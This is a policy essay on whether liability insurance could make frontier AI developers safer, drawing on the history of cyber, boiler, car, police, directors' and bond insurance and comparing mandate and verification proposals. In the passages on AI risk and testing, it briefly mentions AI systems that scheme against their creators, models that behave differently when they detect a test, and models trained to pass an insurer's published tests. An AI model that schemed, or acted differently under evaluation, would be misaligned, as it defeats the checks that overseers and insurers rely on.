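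Companies want insurance for AI. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% said they needed AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But insurers' retreat has not stopped businesses from buying AI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, more than in the whole first half of the year. Sales might have grown even faster with better insurance.

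The argument that insurance encourages good practice is stronger for deployers than for frontier developers. A small software company may lose a hospital's business if it can't prove it is insured, so it has to satisfy an insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very quickly with little cover, and their customers agree to bear most of the risk. An insurer's refusal to cover a new frontier model does not stop its release.

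CSIS's first recommendation is a national database of AI incidents, modeled on the system pilots use to report safety problems, which would help insurers estimate how often AI fails and what the failures cost. It also proposes licensing outside assessors to avoid a problem it sees in cyber insurance. It credits cyber insurers with shaping companies' security practices, but concludes that the market matured for some 20 years without developing a reliable way to verify customers' defenses.

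## Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance covers the costs of hacking and other computer failures, such as lost income, ransom payments and lawsuits. Officials once expected it to make companies more secure, much as some people now expect insurance to make AI safer. Insurers had little effect on their customers' defenses before 2020, but they have since become stricter. Companies that take the precautions insurers ask for tend to make fewer claims, though researchers have not shown how much of this is due to insurers.

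### From breach notices to ransomware

Companies began buying policies against hacking in the late 1990s. Insurers had almost no data, so they guessed at prices. One AIG executive recalled estimating the cost of an attack on a website by imagining a fire that closed the business. But insurers inspected their few customers closely. AIG gave a 25% discount to companies that passed a security audit, and the broker InsureTrust sent auditors to test clients' networks and tell them what to rebuild. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on preventing losses, according to *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024).

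California passed SB 1386 in 2002, after thieves took information about thousands of state employees from a data center in the state. It was the country's first law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal information, and more than half the states had similar laws by 2007. People who learned of a breach could sue, and some breaches affected millions of people. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) cites a survey in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers sold policies to cover these costs, and companies bought them without any insurance mandate.

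In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their terms every year, faster than a regulator could. Researchers had expected similar benefits. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) predicted that lower premiums would give organizations a reason to follow good security practice.

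But the hands-on audits were already disappearing. Cyber insurance was profitable, so more insurers entered the market, and they competed partly by asking less of customers. Woods and Wolff describe a race to the bottom, with companies buying from whichever insurer had the shortest questionnaire and required the fewest security measures.

Ransomware made this approach expensive. Ransomware gangs lock the files of companies of every size and demand money to release them. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. The median share of premiums that the largest American cyber insurers spent on claims rose from about a quarter in 2018 to about three quarters in 2021. AIG's share reached 131%. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. One insurer admitted that it had rebuilt its rules for selecting customers from "my understanding and not from real data".

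### Why premiums did not reward security

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, blame the failure mainly on how insurers set prices. They explain that most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry because they cannot measure how well it protects itself. A company that improves its security therefore pays about the same premium as a careless rival. The flat-price policy in the earlier AI example had the same flaw.

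Charging by revenue still makes commercial sense. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the most important predictor of claims, so an insurer can price a large group of customers fairly well without inspecting any of them. But a company won't reduce its revenue to save on insurance, so the price gives it no reason to improve its security.

Insurers learn little from questionnaires about how well a defense works. For example, a company could truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, found that insurers' application forms underrepresent recommended practices, especially in governance and in recovery from attacks. Insurers could inspect systems instead, but Schwarcz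 and Wolff say that brokers and customers press them to keep the process light.

Insurers also lacked good data on losses. State laws required companies to report stolen personal information but usually not ransomware or espionage, and many victims kept quiet to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. The data also went out of date quickly, because attackers changed their methods as defenses improved. Congress did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022, twenty years after California passed its breach notification law, SB 1386.

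Finally, companies in every industry use the same operating systems and cloud providers, so one flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers limited their exposure by selling small policies, excluding some catastrophes and passing about half of their premiums to reinsurers. Before its 2013 breach, the retailer Target had only $100 million of cover, spread across several insurers, and others had turned it away. Low limits leave a company with a reason to protect itself, but they give each insurer less reason to pay for an inspection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites estimates that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of cyber losses.

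Daniel Woods, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Tyler Moore called cyber insurance "a weak form of governance" in a paper quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Cybersecurity Insurance*. They wrote that its discounts gave companies only a marginal incentive to invest in security.

### The missing incident reports

An insurer should be able to learn from its own claims, because after a serious breach, forensic investigators usually look into how the attackers got in. But the company's lawyers hire and direct the investigators so that legal privilege can keep the findings secret from people suing the company. Privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. Insurers encouraged this practice when lawsuits were the main cost of a breach, and it continued when ransomware became the larger problem.

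*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, breach investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who inside the company could see the findings. They frequently refused to give insurers any written account, and increasingly asked investigators not to write a final report. An insurer can therefore pay for an investigation without learning which defense failed.

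A companion study, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), also found, from 69 expert interviews, that lawyers restrict access to documents. The two studies share three authors, so they are not independent, and interviews can't show how often the practice occurs. But the studies explain why, after two decades of claims, insurers had learned so little about which precautions work.

Courts have given lawyers another reason to avoid written reports. They have increasingly ordered companies to hand over investigators' reports that look like ordinary business documents, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The note also warns that sharing a report with an insurer can weaken its protection from disclosure. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence. Companies could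 then write down what went wrong, and plaintiffs and regulators would still get the facts they need.

Insurers had more influence on what happened after a breach. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* describes how insurers negotiated prices with response firms in advance and stopped sending work to those that performed badly. This can reduce the cost of a breach but does not prevent one.

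### Stricter insurers after 2020

The ransomware losses gave insurers a reason to be stricter, and customers had fewer alternatives. Insurers began to require multi-factor authentication and software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. That probably dates the change too early and gives insurers too much credit. Woods and Wolff found that competition had weakened insurers' influence in those years, and New York's Department of Financial Services already required multi-factor authentication of many banks and insurers by 2018.

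Newer insurers also began scanning customers' internet-facing systems from outside. One warned its policyholders about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were exploiting, and reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. The figure is self-reported, and a comparison over a few months can't separate the effect of the warnings from changes in the gangs' behavior. Some insurers can also see a customer's actual security settings through agreements with cloud providers, though many still use questionnaires as well.

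Since 2014, more than a dozen security vendors have offered warranties that pay customers if their product fails to stop certain attacks. The conditions are often stricter than an insurer's, because a vendor can see how customers use its product. But the warranties are narrow. For example, the backup company Rubrik advertised a $5 million ransomware warranty, but only customers storing at least five petabytes of data could get the full amount.

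### Do these precautions reduce claims?

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared organizations' security measures with their losses or attacks. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, and much of the evidence comes from insurers and brokers.

| Whose data | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
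| Marsh (insurance broker) | Clients' questionnaires and their claims | Secure configuration had the strongest link to fewer claims, and multi-factor authentication the weakest of 11 measures |
| Coalition (insurer) | Policyholders' software and their claims | Companies using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to claim |
| At-Bay (insurer) | Policyholders' email systems and their claims | 0.19% of those using Microsoft's Exchange claimed, against 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email |
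| Microsoft (software vendor) | User accounts with and without multi-factor authentication | Multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of a break-in by 99% |
| Gandal and colleagues (academics) | Israeli firms' own reports of their defenses and attacks | Six basic measures were linked to a fall in the share of firms attacked from 80% to 42% |

Marsh's study comes closest to testing what insurers ask for. According to Computer Weekly and Taylor Fry's *Effective cyber hygiene*, it matched questionnaires from clients in the United States and Canada with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021, when ransomware losses peaked. Secure configuration (replacing risky default settings with safer ones) scored 5.58 on Marsh's scale, compared with 1.44 for multi-factor authentication.

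The precautions may not have caused all of the difference. Companies that take one precaution are often better run in other ways, and Marsh tested each measure separately without adjusting for this. Another study in the review found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Since a second login step does not help a company recover locked files, the gap probably reflects better overall management. Such comparisons can also understate the benefit of precautions, because banks have strong defenses but attract more attacks.

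Multi-factor authentication protected individual accounts in Microsoft's data far better than it protected whole companies in Marsh's. The companies may have used it inconsistently or faced more determined attackers. Woods and Seymour, who have a commercial interest in cyber insurance, conclude that how a company carries out a precaution seems to matter more than whether it has one. Their conclusion supports Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about questionnaires.

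The studies measure the effect of precautions, not the effect of being insured. To measure the effect of insurance, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without it, or follow companies as an insurer changed its demands. Insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, fell in 2022, but Woods and Wolff caution that the war in Ukraine may have contributed by disrupting ransomware gangs. Higher premiums also lower the ratio, even if claims stay the same.

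### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malware called NotPetya, which spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. The drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2021 and 2023, holding that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack of this kind on a civilian company. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez settled a similar $100 million dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

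Merck's property insurers had not clearly decided whether to cover hacking, so they had little reason to charge for the risk or check the company's defenses. The Lloyd's insurance market responded by requiring property policies, starting in 2020, to state whether they covered cyber losses, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. Lloyd's later told insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from specialist cyber policies. These exclusions can still lead to disputes because the insurer has to show who was behind the attack.

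AI insurance is developing in a similar way. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to exclude AI, while other insurers' policies still do not mention AI. Some insurers may want to cover a deployer's mistakes but exclude failures in the developer's model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends this, but warns that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's settings caused an error.

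Trout defends insurers' pricing by pointing out that the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, although NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion. But Merck's NotPetya claim was under property policies, so it would not have affected the cyber loss ratio. By Trout's own yardstick, a ratio below 40% also suggests that insurers were charging too much. He blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected networks, but AIG's ratio had already risen from 36% in 2018 to 55% in 2019. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concedes that being right about total losses is little evidence that insurers price each customer's risk correctly.

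### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do as cyber insurers did: base premiums on a customer's size and industry, and help customers avoid liability, for example by supplying lawyers or requiring safeguards that look good in court. They would rather have regulators require incident reports, audits and tests. They accept that insurers may do better where data is plentiful, as with self-driving cars.

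There are only a few frontier AI developers, whereas cyber insurers came to sell thousands of small policies, which cannot pay for much inspection. If an insurer spends 5% of each premium on checking customers, a $10,000 premium pays for $500 of work and a $5 million premium pays for $250,000. A frontier developer's insurer could afford to employ AI specialists. But Woods and Wolff point out that insurers found large customers harder to price, because each had its own systems and there were few similar companies to learn from. An insurer with five customers would also be afraid of losing one, and the richest developers can manage without insurance. Trout proposes a single insurer owned jointly by the developers, so that none could move to a more lenient rival.

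AI can also cause harm by accident. Past accidents should be a better guide to future accidents than past cyberattacks are to future attacks, because hackers look for ways around new defenses. For this reason, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects AI risk to be less adversarial than cyber risk, except where AI systems scheme against their creators. That exception covers some of the gravest risks, and criminals who misuse models will adapt too. Frequent releases also make accident data go out of date quickly, as they do for self-driving cars.

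The strongest reason to expect better results from AI insurance is that insurers can test a model's behavior before its release. For example, researchers recently tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models, and their success varied widely even though the models were similarly capable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using such tests in place of missing claims data.

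However, cyber insurers could also have tested their customers. Security firms have long sold simulated attacks on company networks, and early insurers paid for similar checks before competition discouraged them. AI tests can cost less per customer because thousands of deployers use the same model, while every company's network is different. One thorough test of a model could inform all their policies, though an insurer would still have to check each deployer's own safeguards.

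Tests also measure common failures much better than rare ones. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, an insurer can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 0.3%. At just under that rate, the agent could still fail almost 3,000 times in a million tasks. The tests provide even less evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in many years, especially if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

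Even crude premiums might discourage some risky growth. Trout argues that basing premiums on a developer's size and how widely it deploys its models would make rapid expansion more expensive. But the developer would not lower its premium by making each model safer.

Lawyers could undermine AI insurance as they did cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI data, such as how often a model invents facts, is less sensitive than cyber data because it would not help hackers or expose personal information. But plaintiffs could still use it against a developer, so lawyers would have the same reason to keep it confidential.

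Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that AI developers should have to disclose more. California's SB 1386 required companies to announce breaches but not to explain them, so it led to lawsuits while insurers learned little about prevention. The state's SB 53 has a similar gap, because it requires developers to describe a serious safety incident briefly but not to investigate its cause.

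## When have insurers made an industry safer, and when have they failed?

Cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security for two decades, but insurers in some other industries have done better. Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers succeed. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments can. Insurers have detailed accident records and lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas an agency that sets a bad standard does not pay for the damage. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers. They concede that the profit motive "is not a panacea", because insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

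Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think insurers reduce harm in this way much less often than supporters claim. In their view, most of what insurers do only limits the extra risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose an industry would have 100 accidents a year without insurance and 130 with policies that require nothing of customers. If insurers then inspect their customers and the number falls to 110, the inspections have prevented 20 accidents, but the industry is still more dangerous than it would be without insurance. Insurers have a net regulatory effect only if the number falls below 100.

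Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competing insurers have much reason to go that far. An insurer that pays to develop a safer method may lose its newly safe customers to a rival that spent nothing and can charge less.

### Trout's two steps

Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, so Trout tries to work out when they do. He concludes that specialist insurers could make frontier AI safer. His employer, an AI insurer, did not fund the research but stands to gain from that conclusion.

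Trout first asks why companies might take too little care even though victims can sue them. If lawsuits and customers already make a company careful, an insurer has little to improve. The standard example of too little care is a judgment-proof company, which can't pay for all the harm it might cause, but Trout thinks other problems matter more at the AI frontier. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. Developers are racing for customers, and rivals can copy the results of safety research that only one of them paid for. A disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, yet each would rather let the others pay for prevention. Young companies also tend to ignore rare dangers.

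That last point is an intuition, and some of his other evidence is also soft. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but their opinion doesn't establish how much developers should spend.

An insurer might correct these problems because it cares about how much it pays in claims, not which developer wins the race. Trout compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, but gets nothing for protecting them. A company that insures most of the street benefits from the protection to every house it covers, so it has more reason to pay for fire-resistant homes.

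Trout then asks whether insurers are able and willing to do the work. He looks at the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market:

- **Policyholder:** Insurers spend more effort on large customers. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others.
- **Risk:** Insurers do better when claims arrive soon after the mistake that caused them and the law changes slowly. They do worse when a good lawyer can reduce claims more cheaply than a good engineer can.
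- **Insurer:** Specialists understand their customers' work. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have a further advantage because the policyholders keep the savings from fewer accidents.
- **Market:** An insurer with few rivals keeps more of the benefit of its own safety work. Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, shows in a mathematical model that a single insurer can bring prevention up to the best level for society when one customer's precautions also protect others.

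Trout notes a drawback to having a monopoly insurer under negligence law. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the industry normally does, so a safer method adopted by one company can expose all the others to lawsuits. An insurer that covers every company might therefore prefer to keep the standard low.

Trout built the framework partly from the cases below, so they can illustrate it but are a weak test of it.

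### Boilers and electrical goods

Steam boilers powered American factories in the 19th century and often exploded. In 1866, a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspections and insurance together. Its engineers examined a boiler before the policy began and at intervals afterward, and told the owner what to repair. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system behind boiler safety.

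Boiler explosions later became rare, but insurers were not the only cause. Manufacturers got better steel, and governments began to set standards. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and engineers published a national code in the following decade. Owners who paid for inspections were probably also more careful to begin with, so a lower accident rate among insured boilers would not prove that the inspections worked.

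Boilers suited insurers unusually well. An inspector could see rust or a faulty valve, and a boiler changed little between visits. An explosion would also wreck the owner's factory, so the owner had good reason to welcome the inspector. A frontier AI developer's systems change faster, and its worst accidents would mostly hurt people outside the company.

Fire insurers faced a new danger when buildings began to use electricity. According to Weil, they backed a testing laboratory, founded in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers wanted accurate tests because they paid for the damage when buildings burned. UL's mark became a widely trusted sign of safety, though historians have no good way to count the fires it prevented.

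Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks the system still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they look for a mark they can trust. But Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of circuit breakers with the UL mark, and in 1980 its new owner disclosed that the company had obtained UL's approval by deception. Customers could not see the problem until a breaker failed to trip. A laboratory that developers paid to test their AI would face the same danger of cheating, and it would lack the pressure from buyers when the likely victims are strangers to them.

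### Car crash ratings

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund all of it. The institute crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings that are often stricter than the federal government's, according to Ben-Shahar and Logue's Cato Institute article. Trout points out that its insurers cover about 80% of the market, so they could agree to share the cost far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could.

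The institute found that when a car with its best rating for frontal crashes hit one with its worst rating head-on, the driver of the better-rated car was 74% less likely to die. This suggests that the ratings identify safer cars, but it doesn't show how many of those cars carmakers would have built without the ratings.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's test of a narrower frontal crash, introduced in 2012, gives clearer evidence that insurers influenced car design. Most of the first cars tested did badly, and carmakers redesigned their models to pass. But the test struck only the driver's side. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one earned its best rating. Carmakers had responded to the test more than to the danger, and the institute later added a passenger-side rating. AI developers could similarly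 train a model to do well on an insurer's published tests, so the insurer would have to keep some tests secret and change them often.

Insurers also lobbied for airbags. When federal regulators dropped a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags, State Farm challenged the decision in court, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulators had not justified it. Trout says insurers contributed to a 90% fall in traffic deaths per mile driven over the 20th century. Better roads, seat belt laws, campaigns against drunk driving and federal standards also contributed, and nobody has measured the insurers' share separately.

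The best evidence about individual customers comes from drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. Trout cites a study by the economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, which found that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring, and that drivers who accepted became 30% safer while monitored. An AI insurer could offer a similar discount for access to a developer's safety logs. But a driver's insurer pays for a crash whatever caused it, while much of what a developer owes for harm depends on court decisions.

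### Police departments

American towns can owe damages when their police officers violate someone's rights, so many buy liability insurance or pool the risk with other towns. The law professor John Rappaport interviewed people in this business for *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016). Insurers gave departments model policies on matters such as the use of force and strip searches, trained officers, audited departments and charged more for a bad record.

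Insurers could also withdraw cover. In 2010 the pool that insured Maywood, a small city near Los Angeles, stopped covering it after a run of claims, many about the police. The city disbanded its police department and hired the county sheriff to patrol. Few towns can risk a large court judgment without insurance, so even a police chief who resents outside advice has reason to take the threat seriously.

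Rappaport's interviews are good evidence that insurers demanded changes and that some police departments made them. They do not show how many injuries those changes prevented. Insurers care about misconduct mainly when victims can win money for it, and legal immunities defeat many suits against the police.

The largest cities usually insure themselves, so the departments that face the most lawsuits have no insurer to satisfy. The richest frontier developers are in a similar position.

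### Company directors

Directors' and officers' insurance pays for lawsuits over corporate fraud, so insurers that sell it should want to prevent fraud. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006) and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered or help them avoid misconduct.

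Insurers did consider a company's management when setting its premium, but for a large company the premium was too small to change how executives behaved. Baker and Griffith also stress that executives choose the policy, pay for it with shareholders' money and don't much want an insurer to supervise them. An insurer that insisted on supervision could lose the customer. Interviews cannot show how much fraud closer monitoring would have prevented, but it is clear enough that insurers did not monitor.

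This weakens the case that insurers could influence Anthropic through its executives' insurance once its shares trade publicly, because the people who would have to accept the insurer's questions about dangerous models also choose the insurer.

### Bond insurers and rating agencies

Bond insurers promise to pay investors if a borrower does not. American firms such as MBIA and Ambac began with bonds issued by cities and states, which rarely default. They later also guaranteed securities backed by home loans, using models in which a nationwide fall in house prices was very unlikely. When prices did fall, loans failed across the country at once. Both firms lost their top credit ratings in 2008, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy two years later.

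The guarantees may also have made lending worse. Insurance can change the conduct of people other than the policyholder, a problem called third-party moral hazard (*Third Party Moral Hazard*, 2019). Investors with a guarantee had less reason to examine the loans, so lenders found it easier to sell bad ones. The insurers were not the only cause, since many investors bought the securities without a guarantee.

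Credit-rating agencies had given many of these securities their highest grades. The issuers chose and paid the agencies, and could switch to one that gave higher grades. Weil argues that private bodies that certify AI developers for a fee would face the same pressure. He prefers insurers because they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

The bond insurers weaken that argument, because they risked their own money and still misjudged the loans. A firm with money at stake has a reason to judge risks accurately, but it may not know how, and its managers may collect years of fees before a rare loss occurs. Weil accepts that bearing the risk isn't enough, and wants insurers to hold sufficient capital for the losses they promise to cover. AI insurers could make a similar mistake if they treated customers that share a model as separate risks.

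### The liability crisis of the 1980s

Liability insurers cut their prices in the early 1980s, when high interest rates let them earn a good return on premiums before paying claims. In *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (1994), Scott Harrington and Patricia Danzon studied why some insurers charged so little. One possibility they considered was that firms with less to lose from bankruptcy underpriced to win business.

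Interest rates then fell and claims grew. Total premiums for general liability insurance roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986, and some customers, including child care centers and town governments, could not find coverage. Economists still disagree about how much of this came from the earlier price cuts and how much from courts that had made it easier to sue.

Some of the claims arose from decisions companies made decades earlier. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s often fell ill in the 1970s or later, and many old policies covered any injury that began while the policy was in force. An insurer cannot encourage care by raising premiums 20 years after the mistake, when the managers have retired and the company may no longer exist. Trout adds that the employee who sells an underpriced policy may also have left before the claims arrive.

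Pollution was a similar problem. The federal Superfund law of 1980 made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped years before, often without proof of fault. In the mid-1980s insurers added an exclusion to their standard liability policies that removed nearly all cover for pollution. Nineteen states sued under antitrust law, alleging that several insurers had organized a boycott to force changes to the standard policy, including the pollution exclusion. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let part of the case continue because the McCarran-Ferguson Act's antitrust exemption does not protect boycotts. The insurers later settled. States could bring a similar case over AI exclusions only with evidence that insurers had coerced others, since separate decisions to adopt the same optional form would not be enough.

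Some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from underground fuel tanks. Tank owners had to show that they could pay for leaks, and many states set up public funds to help them. These funds charged careful and careless owners the same. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, and owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared individual sites over 14 years and found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%.

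The study compared risk-based insurance with a public fund that ignored risk, rather than with no insurance, so it does not fully answer Abraham and Schwarcz's argument. But it shows that risk-based prices can change behavior. Insurers could judge a tank by its age, material and leak detector, and they had thousands of similar tanks to learn from, but they have no comparable checklist for a frontier model.

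### Which failures could a state regulator correct?

State insurance regulators have the most power over reckless price cuts, because they can reject a premium that is too low. *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility* (2026) argues that ruinous competition is still a problem and that regulators are capable of reviewing prices. But this power matters little for the largest AI developers while they can buy surplus lines cover, which is generally exempt from price review.

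Weak inspection is harder for a regulator to fix, because ordinary insurance law does not require an insurer to inspect anyone. State legislatures solved this for boilers by requiring inspections, and many states let an insurer's engineer do them if the engineer holds a state commission. A legislature could copy this for AI, but the state would need enough experts to judge the inspectors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might also invalidate such a requirement.

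An insurance commissioner can do little about insurers who help customers avoid liability instead of preventing harm. Trout cites research by the law professor Shauhin Talesh, who found that insurers covering discrimination claims mainly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits, not how to treat workers fairly. Cyber insurers had a similar effect when they used lawyers to keep breach reports secret.

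Legislatures can limit such tactics by requiring disclosure or by removing the argument about fault, as workers' compensation laws did for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945 and gives insurers' inspectors and engineers part of the credit. Machines and the mix of jobs also changed in that period, so the fall alone is weak evidence of the insurers' effect. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that safety improved when insurers tied each employer's premium to its own injury record, especially at larger firms.

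Regulators can delay insurers' withdrawal after a large loss but may not be able to prevent it. *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility* proposes that states restrict exit, as Florida did after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 by limiting how many home policies an insurer could drop each year. These limits work best where insurers already have many customers they want to keep. An insurer considering whether to cover OpenAI for the first time might decline if it knew it could not leave.

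The table applies the lessons of these cases to frontier developers. "Favorable" means that the condition makes insurers more likely to reduce harm.

| Condition | Frontier AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing incentives leave room for improvement | Favorable | Developers are racing each other, and many potential victims are strangers who have no influence as customers |
| The customer needs the insurance | Unfavorable | The richest developers can pay for most accidents themselves, like the largest cities |
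| The insurer can check the precautions | Mixed | It can test a model before release, but it cannot easily judge managers' decisions or very rare failures |
| The risk is stable and claims arrive quickly | Unfavorable | Developers replace models every few months, and courts are still deciding what they owe |
| Preventing harm is cheaper than avoiding blame | Mixed | Most suits depend on fault or a disputed defect, which rewards good lawyers, but developers can also fix one model for all its users |
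| The insurer has a lot at stake | Unfavorable | OpenAI's reported cover was at most $300 million |
| The insurer is a specialist or a mutual | Mixed | Specialists such as AIUC mostly cover deployers, and developers have not formed a mutual |
| The insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | Mixed | A few developers could share one insurer, but today's insurers compete and can copy each other's methods |
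| Insurers stay after a large loss | Unfavorable | Many are already excluding AI, before any catastrophe |

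## Could a state require AI developers to carry insurance?

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have passed a law requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, and no legislator appears to have introduced one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six frontier AI bills from five states, up to June 2026. Insurance is not among the shared duties it lists, which include writing and publishing a safety plan and assessing a model's dangers. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, so an obscure proposal may exist.

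Legislators have concentrated on liability and inspection rather than insurance. A New York bill, in committee since January, would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using them (BillTrack50, *NY A08833*, 2025). A New Jersey bill would hold chatbot providers liable to injured users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026). Missouri's SB 859 and Ohio's HB 469 come closest to requiring that developers be able to pay damages. Both would let courts pursue a parent company that deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to cover them.

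### Insurers, private verifiers or regulators?

The main alternative to an insurance mandate is a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several competing private bodies. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation.

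Weil reports that Connecticut's new AI law creates a pilot program with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes a Virginia law that directs a state commission to study the subject.

The table sets the two insurance proposals beside Ball's plan and the direct regulation that Schwarcz and Wolff prefer.

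| Proposal | Who checks the developer | What the state requires | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | An insurer | Broad liability cover, with the insurer disclosing its risk assessments | The developer stays fully liable |
| Trout | One specialist insurer, ideally a mutual that developers own | About $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes | The developer stays liable, preferably without proof of fault |
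| Ball and Fathom | An IVO that the developer chooses and pays | Nothing, because joining is voluntary | Certified developers gain protection from some lawsuits |
| Schwarcz and Wolff | Regulators and outside auditors | Incident reports, audits and tests | Lawsuits continue but do little about the gravest risks |

Weil's main complaint about IVOs is that developers would choose lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies. IVO supporters answer that government can revoke a lenient IVO's license. The threat would be stronger if revocation also cancelled the legal protection of every developer that IVO had certified. But Weil points out that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such officials would have less need for IVOs.

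An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so Weil thinks the state could supervise it with ordinary insurance expertise. Officials would set the minimum coverage and check that the insurer could pay claims. The insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an independent firm to evaluate the risk.

This argument works for accidents that an insurer can afford to cover. Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $200,000. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year and save the insurer $100,000. Weil concedes that for such disasters an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false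 ones and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. But the state would then still need experts to tell false assessments from honest mistakes, and he doubts it can recruit them.

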